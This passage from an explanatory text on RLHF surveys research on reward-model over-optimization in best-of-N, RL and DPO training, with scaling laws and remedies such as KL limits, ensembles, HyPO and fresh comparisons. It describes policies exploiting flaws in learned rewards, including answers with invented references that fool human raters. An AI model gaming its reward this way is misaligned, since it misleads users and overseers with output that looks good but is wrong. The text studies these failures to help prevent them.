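If any of the N answers contains the trick, one that does will always win, and this becomes more likely as N grows. Quality therefore rises at first and then collapses. This is over-optimization, where pushing the learned score higher makes the true quality worse. An ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because only about two in every 1,000 random pairs of answers would include the trick.

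### Measuring over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and measured how the gold reward changed.

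They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed these curves:

best of N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they run out. Both depend on the reward model. In the curve for best of N, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and fall to zero when d reaches 5. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

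Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimize more. Gao and colleagues point out that purely random, normally distributed errors would only slow the gains, as in the third column of the table above. For the gold reward to fall, there must be another cause, such as the trick.

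This work left open how far a designer can safely go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer that the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√( the smaller of log M and K ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. When K is well below log M, the designer is wasting data. When K is well above it, the policy risks over-optimization. So K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best possible gain by only about 25%.

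They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A simple logarithm fitted nearly as well in several tests, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact square root. They used the gold reward to find the best N. A designer without a gold reward has to find the best N another way, such as by asking people to judge the results.

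Aouad and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which an agent that optimises an imperfect objective over a very large set of outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability.

### Direct fitting over-optimizes too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how far each policy could move from the reference policy and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

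Under all three methods, policies with more freedom improved and then got worse, and those with the most freedom often peaked after seeing only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. The decline was worst in the smallest models and mildest with IPO. Discouraging long summaries did not solve the problem. How accurately a DPO policy ranked pairs of summaries was almost unrelated to how good its own summaries were, so a designer could not have used that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

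Part of the cause is that the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses being compared. Suppose the reference policy gives the polite, blunt and rude replies to the student equal probability. The data contain two comparisons of the polite and blunt replies, and each reply won once. A policy fits these data best if it raises or lowers the probability of both replies by the same factor. It could give each of them 50%, or it could give each 0.5% and the rude reply 99%, and the DPO loss would be the same. Rafailov and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a small simulation, where all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

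The same two comparisons would not determine how a reward model scores the rude reply either. But in the second stage of two-stage RLHF, the penalty applies to the responses the policy actually generates, so it would rise at once if the policy started to produce mostly rude replies. DPO lacks this safeguard because it checks the policy only on the responses in its data.

### How much the data must cover

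Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) express this difference as a theorem in *The Importance of Online Data*. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of a policy's probability of giving a response to the reference policy's probability of giving it. If the learned scores have an average squared error of e on the reference policy's responses, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most about C × √e.

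For DPO, C has to cover every policy that training might produce, while for two-stage RLHF it only has to cover policies near the reference, because the penalty rules out the rest. If all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. So two-stage RLHF can succeed with data that give DPO no guarantee, which is another reason for the gap between the two methods.

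However, the guarantee is often weak. With scores between −5 and 5 and a β of 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 100, which rules out very little. And a real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so DPO's C is always finite, though it may be enormous.

Song and colleagues also propose a fix called HyPO. It trains on the same comparisons as DPO but adds a penalty on responses that the policy generates during training. It needs no reward model or new judgements. On the summarising task, using HyPO instead of DPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49. PPO with a reward model still did better, so DPO's lack of this penalty explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

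### Staying close to a reference policy

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the policy can move from its reference. In the example with the trick, a limit of 3.6 on the KL divergence would stop the designer at N = 100, near the peak. The limit helps two-stage RLHF most directly, and it helps DPO if the designer also checks the policy's own responses, as HyPO does. It adds little to pure imitation, since a cloned policy is already trained to match its reference.

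The limit also blocks real improvements. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. The gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that other training settings might give a different result.

As with the imitators that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied, the KL divergence can be small even when the frequency of a rare response changes greatly. If training raises a harmful response from one time in a million to one in ten, it becomes 100,000 times as common, yet the KL divergence may be only about 1.06. This is why Song and colleagues do not think a KL penalty makes a policy properly cautious.

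### Keeping uncertainty about the reward

A designer can instead make the system cautious about scores that the data do not support, for example by training several reward models and using the lowest score. Suppose an ordinary answer gets 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 from three models, and an answer that uses a trick gets 10, 3 and 1. The answer with the trick would win on the average, 4.7 to 4.0, but it loses when the system uses the lowest score, 1 to 3.8.

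Caution mostly helps the explicit approach, which has a separate score to be cautious about before any policy acts on it. A system with a full human model can go further, because it can keep several accounts of what the user wants and ask the user when they conflict. DPO has no intermediate step at which to apply caution, but an imitator can still use its uncertainty to decide when to ask for help.

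Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a cautious estimate succeeds, if the data cover enough. But reward models trained on the same comparisons can share the same mistake, in which case even the lowest of their scores is too high. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of their errors. Song and colleagues add that one method with a strong guarantee takes too much computation to use on large language models.

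### Collecting fresh comparisons

New data from the system's own behaviour help every approach. Imitation can use DAgger to collect them, while two-stage RLHF and DPO can have people compare the policy's latest responses. These comparisons are unusually informative because optimisation exposes the errors. In the example, 100 random pairs of answers have only an 18% chance of including the trick at least once, but about 63 of 100 winners, each chosen from 1,000 answers, would have it. Once people have marked those answers down, the designer can retrain the reward model or the policy.

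New comparisons correct the error only if people notice that the reference is invented. If it convinces them, their comparisons will reinforce the error. The same happens when a user cannot check the answers to hard questions. With a human model, the designer could give that user's choices on hard questions less weight and ask for judgements on questions the user can check, but only if the model correctly identifies which questions those are.
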